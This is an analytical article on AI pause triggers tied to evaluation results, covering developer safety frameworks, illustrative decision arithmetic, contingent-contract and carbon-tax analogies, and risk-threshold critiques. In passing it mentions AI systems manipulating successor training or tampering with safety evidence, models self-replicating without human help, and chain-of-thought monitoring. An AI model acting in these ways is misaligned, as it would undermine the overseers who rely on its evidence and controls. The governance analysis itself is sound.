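# Pause triggers for AI development based on test results instead of agreed risk estimates

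## What a pause trigger is, and the disagreement it is meant to get round

A pause trigger is an observation, named in advance, that obliges an AI developer to stop training a model, using it internally or releasing it until a stated condition holds. The observation usually comes from a capability evaluation, which measures what the model can do, for example through a set of tasks or a trial with human participants. The idea took shape in 2023 in response to a practical problem. A few competing companies build the most capable models, and a company that stops alone may lose ground to the others. By early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were both suggesting that no single developer could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An effective halt would therefore probably have to be joint, and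 the people who would have to agree to it differ widely on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

AI developers' positions on risk differed widely in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies twice a year, reported in its July *AI Safety Index* (2026) that the leaders of the French developer Mistral consistently played down the risks of the most advanced models and at times dismissed them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also from July, Anthropic counts existential threats among the risks it has to manage, but argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others pressed on. According to the news outlet RBC-Ukraine, in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI declared on 30 November that it would rather forgo superintelligent AI than risk humanity losing control of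 its future, and urged other leading laboratories to adopt the same principle. These positions are attitudes rather than risk estimates in the strict sense, which are stated probabilities of a given harm. Talks on a joint halt would therefore have little to start from if they had to begin by settling the probability.

Several developers have nevertheless accepted a pause in principle. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All of these positions depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms, and nobody has offered to stop first. They also don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

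One proposal is to use test results to trigger a pause in AI development. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a September 2023 post by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, is the founding statement of this approach. METR hoped to appeal both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think it is too early to worry. If developers make further progress conditional on evaluation results, neither group has to accept the other's forecast beforehand.

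### The parts of an if-then commitment

A pause trigger is based on an if-then commitment. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes its general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if they are not. Holden Karnofsky wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and later led the development of the third version of Anthropic's policy.

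A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. It is usually described in words, not as a test score. Biological weapons are a convenient example because nearly every developer with a published policy covers them. Anthropic's threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

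Safeguards are measures that keep such an ability from doing harm. Developers can limit what users get from the model, for instance by training it to refuse harmful requests, automatically filtering its answers, and monitoring for misuse. They can also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because a thief could retrain the model to stop refusing. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

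In this scheme, a developer has to pause only if its safeguards are not ready when the model crosses the threshold. Karnofsky therefore reserves if-then commitments for dangers whose safeguards are expensive or need long preparation, since a developer can apply a cheap fix as soon as the danger looks plausible. In its post, METR asks developers to decide in advance which observations would show that continuing is unsafe, which protections would contain the danger, how testing will catch the warning signs in time, and whether they are prepared to stop if protections fall behind. It also asks how outsiders could verify that a developer is keeping its word. METR thought the pause might have to be indefinite for the most extreme abilities, such as automating AI research.

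### Training, internal use and release

A trigger can halt public release, internal use or further development, depending on which safeguard is missing. In the biology example, a model could guide a novice through making a weapon. If the developer cannot stop users from extracting that help, METR's post would have it withhold the model from its own staff as well as the public. If the developer cannot protect the weights from theft, it would have to secure them as far as possible and stop developing models with the same ability until its security improved. Both safeguards are needed because refusal training does not prevent theft, and securing the weights does not stop users from getting help through prompts.

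OpenAI builds the distinction into its levels. METR's December 2025 comparison of published frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, reproduces the wording. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI then requires adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and it promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for a model named Astra.

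Internal use received less attention at first, though some dangers arise there before any customer sees the model. Anthropic's policy includes the possibility that AI systems used heavily inside an AI company could manipulate the training of their successors or tamper with the evidence on their safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate stages for research, practical work by employees and release, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. It also reports that the company paused internal training and held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra. These are different kinds of pause, since a company can postpone a release while its engineers go on using the model. Outsiders therefore learn little from the word "pause" until they know which activity has stopped.

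### From a test score to a catastrophe

Whatever the trigger halts, the reasoning behind it runs from a score to a capability and from the capability to a risk.

The score comes from an experiment. Karnofsky describes one that would settle the biology question. Researchers would give the model and some basic equipment to determined, reasonably talented people without deep expertise, instruct them to produce and release a particular weapon, and compare them with a control group that lacks the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it by having both groups attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work, with a harmless substitute organism and in less time. The model's uplift is how many more tasks the group with the model completes than the control group.

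Inferring the capability from uplift in the trial assumes that the model could also guide a novice through the real task. The trial may overstate the model's ability, since the substitute tasks may leave out whatever defeats most amateurs. It may also understate that ability if the test harness (the software around the model) provided too few tools or attempts, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Easy tests can still rule a capability out, since a model that cannot answer textbook questions about pathogens is very unlikely to be able to guide someone through growing one. Because passing the easy tests doesn't establish that a model has the capability, Karnofsky proposes "limit evals" for models that pass them. These are the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and use for decisions. A model that did well on those might still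 lack the dangerous capability, but there would be no practical way left to find out, and he argues that a developer should then assume a strong possibility that the capability is there.

The inference from capability to risk depends mostly on facts outside the laboratory, such as how many people want to release a pathogen, how many of them would try if they had an expert adviser, and whether they could get the materials. Karnofsky points out that only a small share of the population has the necessary expertise, that fewer still would want to use it, and that effective limits on access to DNA synthesis might contain the danger even if the model were a perfect tutor. But the harm, judging by COVID-19, could reach trillions of dollars. In the framework that METR reproduces, Meta treated the inference from capability to risk as a separate inquiry. If a model appeared to make an attack scenario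 possible, the company would pause development while it investigated whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophic outcome.

A little notation keeps the two inferences apart. Write S for the test result, C for the model's having the capability, and D for a catastrophe if development continues without new safeguards. Then

P(D | S) = P(C | S) × P(D | C, S) + P(not C | S) × P(D | not C, S)

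The left-hand side is the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that test result and no new safeguards. If a model without the capability adds little danger, the second product is small and the first makes up most of the total. Suppose two developers look at the same trial and agree that the model has the capability with 80% probability, but one puts the chance of catastrophe given the capability at 10% and the other at 0.1%. Their conditional risks are then about 8% and 0.08%, a hundredfold difference, even though they agree about the trial. If they instead agreed on the 10% but put the probability of the capability at 80% and 20%, their conditional risks would be about 8% and 2%. The figures are invented, but they show that agreeing on a test result narrows the disagreement about whether the model has the capability, not the one about how dangerous the capability is.

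### Where developers attach the trigger

A developer can write a trigger in terms of the score, the capability or the risk. The examples below use wordings METR collected in December 2025.

| The trigger names | Whose rule | Condition | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score | xAI | The model answers 1 in 20 or more of the restricted queries in a biology and chemistry benchmark | Release |
| A score | Magic | The model passes 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, before the company has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities | Further development |
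| A capability | OpenAI | The model meaningfully helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | Release, until safeguards suffice |
| A capability | Meta | The model would uniquely enable an attack scenario that could lead to catastrophe, and mitigation fails | Development |
| A risk | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The developer does not find the systemic risks acceptable | Development, sale and use |

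Most frameworks are based on capabilities, but METR singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. xAI's score is unusual because it measures how often the model gives an answer it should withhold, which tests a safeguard more than an ability. Under the European rule, signatories must define their risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates.

In October 2024 Anthropic moved away from scores, replacing tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests may miss new dangers or may be stricter than the threshold warrants. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 moves partly toward scores. According to RBC-Ukraine, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each successive capability threshold. RBC-Ukraine also reports that OpenAI regards perplexity, a measure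 of how well a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score for tracking progress, to be combined with other tests.

A test score is the easiest kind of trigger for outsiders to check, but it is the least direct measure of the harm people care about. A trigger defined by risk refers to that harm directly, and it brings back the disagreement over probabilities that the trigger was supposed to avoid. Developers can agree on a capability threshold written in words, such as one about novices and weapons, without agreeing on a probability, but somebody still has to decide whether a given set of results meets it.

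### How many frameworks still contain a halt

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, counts eleven other companies that had followed by early 2026. Much of the growth came after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds for severe risk and publish frameworks. Four more have joined since. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six of the twenty that had published nothing by late 2025, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, while IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish a framework. A joint halt that relied on published thresholds would not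 cover any of these four companies.

Not every framework includes a trigger. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for halting release, and Cohere had neither kind. The eight clauses on development also differ in strength. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, committed to pausing work on a model's capabilities if it could not reach the necessary level of security. NVIDIA mentioned only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which is hardly a trigger because it doesn't specify what observation would lead to a pause.

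The number has since fallen, because Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment in February 2026. In version 3.4 of its policy, still the latest listed in METR's *Published company policies* in November 2026, Anthropic promises delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors, and says that it "would strongly consider" pausing in others. At most seven developers therefore still have a commitment to halt development that does not depend on rivals. The Future of Life Institute judges that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A weakened pledge may still contain a halt, so the count depends on how strictly one reads the clauses. On the strictest reading, four of the eight commitments remain,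 those of Magic, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA, assuming the companies have not changed them. METR's comparison lists Magic and G42 among the companies that had not yet trained and deployed a frontier model.

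## The case for agreeing on tests instead of probabilities

METR (named ARC Evals in 2023) called its policies "desirable under both high and low estimates of risk". Someone who expects dangerous abilities soon can agree to a rule that stops development when tests find them. Someone who thinks the fear is overblown can agree to it too, because they expect the tests to find nothing and development to continue.

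METR reworded the argument within a month. Its September 2023 version offered a "pragmatic middle ground" and proposed measurement as an alternative to "arguing over the likelihood of future dangers". On 26 October, METR replaced "pragmatic middle ground" with "broad appeal" and predicted that the policies would lead to the right pauses only "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" It added that it expected voluntary commitments to fall short. A footnote explained that some readers had worried that the earlier text might seem to recommend conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, effective worldwide pause. The October version makes the narrower claim that policies of this kind improve on business as usual if the tests are good enough.

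In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that people can adopt an if-then commitment without deciding whether major AI risks are imminent, which he described as a polarised question. People who think a model will soon be able to coach novices through making a weapon would expect the commitment to bring important safeguards soon, while those who think such a model will come late or never would expect to do little more than run the tests. Karnofsky also thought the commitment could help with planning, because a company that predicts the capability in a given number of years can work out how much to spend on security before then. He has since changed his mind about how far test results can bind a developer.

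Other supporters of conditional pauses added practical reasons in 2023. Almost anyone can agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and fewer people object to a condition that plainly refers to harm. A conditional pause also comes later than an immediate one, when safety researchers have more capable models to study and the public has clearer evidence of danger. One suggested trigger was a model that could complete, with 80% reliability, 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help. The developer would then have to stop until it could show that the associated risks would not arise.

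### Two developers and one trigger

Karnofsky builds his main example on a provisional assumption, that some version of the commitment has benefits greater than its costs. A little arithmetic shows when two developers with very different forecasts would both accept that assumption. Let S now be a pass on a test of a dangerous ability, with D as before. Before anyone runs the test,

P(D) = P(S) × P(D | S) + P(not S) × P(D | not S)

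A pause trigger acts only on the first product, which is the risk after a warning, and not on the second, which is the risk without one. P(D | S) is the conditional risk of D given S.

Suppose developer A thinks a warning result on the test is 60% likely and would mean a 10% risk of catastrophe, while developer B puts these figures at 5% and 4%. The probability of a warning followed by a catastrophe is then 6% for A and 0.2% for B. These estimates differ by a factor of thirty, and a negotiation over them would probably fail. Now suppose that a halt would prevent the catastrophe, and that each developer would lose 1 unit from a halt and 100 from a catastrophe. If the warning comes, halting would spare A an expected loss of 10 units and B an expected loss of 4, so both would sign an agreement to halt on that result. The table compares this agreement with a halt today, counting only the risk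 after a warning, and adds a version of B that is less worried about the result. All the figures are invented.

| | A | B | B with a lower conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the test result | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Conditional risk | 10% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Risk after a warning | 6% | 0.2% | 0.025% |
| Net value of halting today | +5 | −0.8 | −0.975 |
| Net value of halting once the result comes | +9 | +3 | −0.5 |

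B refuses an immediate pause, because it would lose 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.2, but it accepts a conditional one. The value of signing in advance is P(S) × (100 × P(D | S) − 1), which is 5.4 units for A and 0.15 for B. The probability of the test result, P(S), affects the size of that value but not whether it is a gain or a loss. A developer gains from signing if its conditional risk, P(D | S), is higher than the loss from a halt divided by the loss from a catastrophe, which is 1% here. If B's conditional risk were 0.5%, it would refuse to sign however likely it thought the result was.

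A and B can therefore disagree as much as they like about whether the result will ever come, and also about the conditional risk as long as both put it above 1%. But they have to value the halt in roughly the same way. If B counted a halt as a loss of 5 units, it would refuse at a conditional risk of 4%. The argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that real sceptics would take the result seriously enough to agree to a halt if they saw it.

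Inaccurate tests undermine the agreement, and the sceptic is the first to withdraw. METR was not sure that anyone could build tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. Suppose the test also flags harmless models in another 20% of cases. B now expects the result with a probability of 25%, but its estimate of the overall danger is unchanged, so its conditional risk falls from 4% to 0.8% and it withdraws. A's conditional risk falls only to 7.5%.

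Karnofsky notes that a false alarm can occur when a model passes a test by recalling similar tasks from its training data. To guard against the opposite error, missing a dangerous model, he suggests a buffer, which means requiring the safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present. A buffer gives A more protection, but it also halts some models that would have turned out harmless. If there were too many of these halts, B would not sign the agreement.

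The calculation also assumes that a halt prevents the danger. If rivals would build the same model anyway, a developer that stops alone prevents less of it. If B's halt removed only a fifth of the danger, B would expect to save 0.8 units but lose 1. METR suggested a clause for this situation that developers could write into their policies. It would let a developer continue in some scenarios if it thinks its rivals' progress is unacceptably dangerous and has exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own work is no longer safe. If every developer accepted the same trigger, B would again expect to save the full 4 units.

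A may worry more about a catastrophe that comes without a warning from the tests, either because they missed the ability or because nobody thought to look for it. If A puts P(D | not S) at 5%, this risk adds 2 percentage points to the 6 it already counts, and the trigger doesn't reduce those 2 points. A would then gain 7 units from a halt today but only 5.4 from signing the trigger. A still has good reason to sign, since B won't agree to stop now, and good reason to keep asking for an immediate pause. METR's footnote of October 2023 is consistent with doing both.

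The October text is less consistent about what a negative result means. In the summary, development continues where worries about dangerous capabilities "have not yet emerged", but later it continues where they "were overblown". A test that finds no dangerous capabilities supports at most the first wording, because the next model may have them.

### Why the promise has to come before the result

Before the test, both developers expect to be proved right. A expects the result to trigger the halt it wants, while B sees a 5% chance of losing 1 unit, an expected loss of only 0.05 units. If the result does trigger the halt, B loses the whole unit, and by then it has a finished model and perhaps customers waiting for it. Companies give up income they might earn someday more readily than income they are about to earn. Supporters of conditional pauses therefore urged companies to commit while the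 strictest conditions still applied only to future models.

B should still want to halt, because it put the risk at 4% if this result occurred, and it has now occurred. But B now has a strong motive to revise that estimate. It may decide that the test was easier than it looked, or that success in the test doesn't carry over to the real task, and it may even be right. A promise made beforehand records what B thought the result would mean when it had little at stake. That record is useful only if the promise describes the result so precisely that B can't later deny that it has occurred.

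B is willing to sign because it expects to lose little by doing so, but this also makes its signature weak evidence of what it believes. The version of B that puts the conditional risk at 0.5% would lose half a unit by halting. It thinks the result is only 5% likely, so its expected loss from signing is 0.025 units, which it might accept for a reputation for caution. It would then want to escape the promise as soon as the result came in. Even if every developer signed, several could be like this, and nobody could tell them from the sincere ones until a model passed the test.

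Deciding when to end a pause raises a similar difficulty. Critics pointed out in 2023 that a company that decides for itself when the danger has passed faces the same competitive pressure that drove it to build the model. They also objected to assuming that a pause would be temporary, because there might be no known way to make the next generation of models safe.

### Contracts that depend on the outcome

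Negotiators call this a contingent contract, one whose terms depend on how an uncertain event turns out. *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*, an article from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, gives the example of a builder who promises to finish an extra room in two months and a homeowner who doubts it. Instead of arguing about the date, the homeowner can offer a 5% bonus for finishing on time and demand a 5% penalty for any delay. Lawrence Susskind, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose work the article draws on, says that such terms let the parties "live with" their differences. They also expose bluffing, because a builder who believes his own date should be glad to accept them.

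The same reasoning can put pressure on an AI developer. A company that tells the public its models are nowhere near dangerous should have little to lose by promising to halt development if they turn out to be dangerous. If it refuses, it would be useful to know whether it expects to meet the condition for halting or thinks that meeting it would prove little.

Contingent terms have also drawn objections. Guhan Subramanian, a professor of business and law at Harvard, warns in the article from the university's Program on Negotiation that the other party may know more. The doubting homeowner may be wrong about the builder and overpay through the bonus. *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* describes a company that wanted designs from an artist and considered paying her a royalty on each set it sold. The offer suggested that the company feared poor sales, when it needed to convince her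 that the sets would sell well. A royalty might also have given the company a reason to market the sets less, so the two sides settled on a fixed fee.

Both problems are worse with a pause trigger. The developer knows its model better than anyone else and usually runs the test, so it has the private information and can affect the outcome. A developer that must stop if its model does well has a reason not to try very hard to make it do well.

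People also don't always reach such agreements when they could. The psychology article *It's a Bet!* argues that negotiators are most likely to reach them when they thoroughly explore how to build on their differing expectations. Talks that began with each side defending its own probability of catastrophe would be a poor setting for that.

A pause trigger also differs from the builder's contract in that neither side compensates the other. When the trigger goes off, both developers stop. B's main reward for signing might have been that people like A would drop their demand for an immediate pause, but METR clarified in October 2023 that its policies were not meant to offer that exchange.

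### A carbon tax tied to measured temperature

Climate policy offers a closer parallel, because it also involved a dispute over a large and distant danger. Ross McKitrick, an economist at the University of Guelph and a critic of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), proposed a carbon dioxide tax that would rise only if the atmosphere warmed. His 2007 formula, quoted by the economics site Econlib, would have set the tax in dollars per tonne at 20 times the three-year average of the temperature anomaly in the tropical troposphere, the layer of air from near the surface up to about 16 kilometres over the tropics. The anomaly is the departure from a baseline in degrees Celsius. At the time the formula gave a tax of $4.70 a tonne, and each further tenth of a degree would have added $2. The IPCC projected warming of 0.2 to 1.2 degrees a decade in that region, which would have raised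 the tax by $4 to $24 every ten years.

Sceptics could accept the tax because they expected it to stay low, and people alarmed about warming could accept it because they expected it to rise. By 2013 McKitrick was proposing a starting rate of about $10 in *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions*. The rate would pass $200 by 2100 if the highest forecasts were right. "Everybody will expect to get the policy they think best," he wrote. He thought the tax would also reward good forecasting, since a company planning a power plant would lose money if it relied on a bad climate model.

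*Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule* (McKitrick and Lee, 2017) puts the idea into a mathematical model of voting. In the model, wider disagreement about future warming weakens support for a fixed tax. A tax tied to temperature wins a majority however much voters disagree, and this result holds to some extent even when voters misrepresent their views. This is the closest thing to a formal proof of METR's argument. But it depends on voters expecting the tax to change as they would want, which assumes that they accept both the temperature measurements and the formula that converts them into a tax. For AI, that would mean accepting both the test and the estimate of risk given its result.

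McKitrick presented the plan at the House of Lords in 2013, where it alarmed some of the audience (The Register, 2013). One objection was that the tax responds to warming that has already happened. McKitrick answered that investors would act on the tax rate they expected in ten years' time. Environmentalists might complain that a $10 tax would hardly reduce emissions, but he replied that it would soon rise if they were right about warming. Others feared that the climate responds too slowly for the tax to rise in time. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Let policy follow science*, McKitrick argued that the delay comes from the oceans, that the tropical troposphere reacts faster, and that learning late is better than never learning.

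These answers suit a tax better than a halt. If a tax stays too low for some years, later increases can partly make up for the harm, but a dangerous model that passes its test too late may already have done the damage. The tax also rises a few dollars at a time, so a small error in the temperature causes a small error in the policy. With a pass mark, a small error in the score can decide whether a company stops work altogether. A power company also can't change the temperature over the tropics to lower its tax bill, whereas a developer can change a score through its choice of prompts and tools.

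The choice of temperature measure was also open to dispute. McKitrick noted in his Christian Science Monitor article that official assessments had found no significant warming in the tropical troposphere, although climate models projected the strongest effect there. He thought this was a reason to watch that region, because continued stability would refute the models. Someone who accepted the models and distrusted the measurements could have feared that a tax tied to that region would stay low while the rest of the planet warmed. Developers who agree to stop debating probabilities likewise have reason to argue over which test to use, since each can guess which tests its models will pass.

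### OpenAI's thresholds of November 2026

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up a version of the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They want safeguards at successive capability thresholds and limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed people. Those limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. They don't give a probability of catastrophe or ask anyone to accept one. Their case for a shared standard rests on OpenAI's experience in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what they call a real competitive cost, without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable rules.

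Altman and Brockman name a measure, perplexity, but no test that a model could pass or fail, and they don't identify the "other evaluations" they would use with it. They give no score for the first threshold. To go beyond it, a developer would have to meet criteria focused on monitorability, meaning how reliably people can monitor what a model is doing, but Altman and Brockman don't say how anyone would measure that. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal also doesn't specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rule. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, and added that the details would matter a lot.

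OpenAI was more definite about enforcement in 2023. Its *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, for any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict their release. The 2026 essay is more specific about what to measure but doesn't provide for an inspector.

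Most of the detail on perplexity comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. His essay of 22 November was the basis for the proposal, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, log-perplexity is the average of −log p over a text. Lower scores mean better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.76 to choosing among about 2.1.

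Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This would be a pause trigger with a condition for resuming, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he did not set a first limit or a date.

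He concedes that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Laboratories test on different data, and his own figures come from OpenAI's internal code. No particular score corresponds to a task that anyone cares about. Perplexity also misses improvements made after the initial training, especially step-by-step reasoning, which has made models much more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on the published chart, although they are almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would hardly have detected the progress between them.

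A perplexity limit also reverses the 2023 bargain. METR and Karnofsky had in mind people who disagreed about whether a dangerous result would ever come but could agree on what to do if it did. With perplexity, the result is fairly predictable. OpenAI's chief scientist extrapolates from recent progress to scores of 0.68 to 0.70, where he expects further transformative abilities, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart. If the limit lay in that range, developer B could no longer sign expecting never to have to stop. It would have to weigh a nearly certain halt against a conditional risk for which the score is almost no evidence. The evaluations that Altman and Brockman leave unnamed would have to link the score to a particular harm.

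## The case that a test threshold already contains a risk estimate

To choose a sensible score for triggering a pause, somebody has to judge how much harm is likely at that score and how much is too much. Critics of capability thresholds argue that under METR's bargain, people still make this judgment but no longer write it down. On this view, two developers who agree to pause at a certain result have also accepted the risk of continuing below it, and the critics want them to state how large that risk is.

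Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards in European and international bodies, made this argument in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), a month after METR published its post. He compares METR's questions with ISO 31000, a general risk management standard. Under ISO 31000, an organisation first specifies how much risk it may take and of what kind, a step that METR's questions leave out. Campos argues that a developer who skips this step can't show that a model below the threshold is safe.

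His example is a threshold that refers to the majority of people with any life sciences degree. He asks whether it would be fine if only 10% of them could now create a bioweapon, and answers: "Maybe, maybe not. But without clear criteria, you can't tell." "Majority" is a sensible limit only if one has some idea of how many graduates would try, how many would succeed and how many deaths are tolerable. A developer that chose it without considering those questions has still accepted a level of risk, but doesn't know what it is.

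Campos would prefer a limit such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. Outsiders could then judge whether the limit was reasonable and whether the safeguards met it, and the developer would find it harder to move the limit later. He also asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers for the yearly probability that a model at the third safety level in Anthropic's policy of the time would cause human extinction. Their estimates went as high as 5%, given how poorly developers could then measure capabilities. This informal poll is weak evidence about the danger, but it suggests that a threshold can look cautious until someone estimates the risk it allows.

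### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. For example, a developer might promise to add no more than a set number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Other industries have used such limits for decades. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

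Many industries set two limits in this way. Between the two limits, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Adding a lower limit would make a pause trigger less all-or-nothing, because developers would have duties as they approached the upper one.

Risk thresholds also put different dangers on a common scale. A developer with separate capability thresholds for autonomy and persuasion may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. If it expressed both risks in expected deaths or economic damage, it could compare them and divide its safety spending accordingly.

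Explicit estimates could loosen a threshold as well as tighten it. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict, because malicious people may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences. Campos expects a calculation to show that developers accept too much risk, but a sceptic might welcome the same calculation because it could show that thresholds are too strict.

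European rules combine the two kinds of threshold. The AI Act, as Koessler and colleagues quote it, requires measures against systemic risks to consider both severity and probability. The EU Code of Practice requires risk tiers to include capabilities but makes probabilities optional. A signatory can therefore define its tiers entirely by capability, but it must also find the risks acceptable before it goes ahead, and it can hardly do that without some view of how likely the harm is.

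Someone also has to choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to do so, because the public bears much of the risk. Campos makes a similar point about METR's clause for developers whose rivals are more dangerous. He argues that every developer thinks of itself as the responsible one, so every developer could invoke the clause.

### From a tolerated risk to a test score

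Koessler and colleagues describe three steps for deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold. A developer or regulator first decides how much risk to tolerate, then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to a harm, and finally uses the model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. A pause trigger based on test results needs a fourth step, which is to translate that capability level into a test score.

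*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model starts from the number of people with various levels of training and the share of them who could make the virus. It then estimates how many would try in a given year, how often they would get past the police and other defences, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, drew the inputs from case studies, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey.

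Righetti puts the yearly probability of such an epidemic at 0.15% without the new AI capabilities. He then supposes that AI helps attackers plan and raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, from about 1% to about 11%. Under these assumptions, the yearly probability rises to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. This is one answer to Campos's question about 10% of graduates, although Righetti's group includes more than people with life sciences degrees.

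The same calculation works in reverse. If several developers agree to tolerate a yearly probability of 0.5%, they can use the table to convert that figure into a pause trigger for a controlled uplift trial.

| Step | Input | Result | Status of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the tolerated yearly risk | 0.5% | A limit of 0.5% | A choice about values |
| Subtract the risk that exists anyway | 0.15% | Room for another 0.35 percentage points | Righetti's estimate, with a range of 0.02% to 1.4% |
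| Divide by the risk that the capability adds | 0.85 points for every 10-point rise in able graduates | Capability threshold: a rise of 4.1 points | Righetti's estimate, plus a guess that risk rises in a straight line |
| Convert real ability into success in the trial | Half of those who pass the trial could do the real task | A difference of 8.2 points between the groups | A guess |
| Allow for chance | 100 people in each group, and at most a 1 in 20 chance of missing a model at the threshold | Stop at 3 or more extra successes | A choice about cost and caution |

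The last step lowers the trigger a long way because the trial is small. A model exactly at the capability threshold would produce about eight extra successes on average, but sometimes only three or four by chance. If two people in the control group would normally succeed, the developers have to stop at three extra successes to catch such a model 19 times out of 20. They would then also stop in about one in ten trials of a model that gave no help. False alarms like these drove sceptical developer B out of the agreement in the earlier example.

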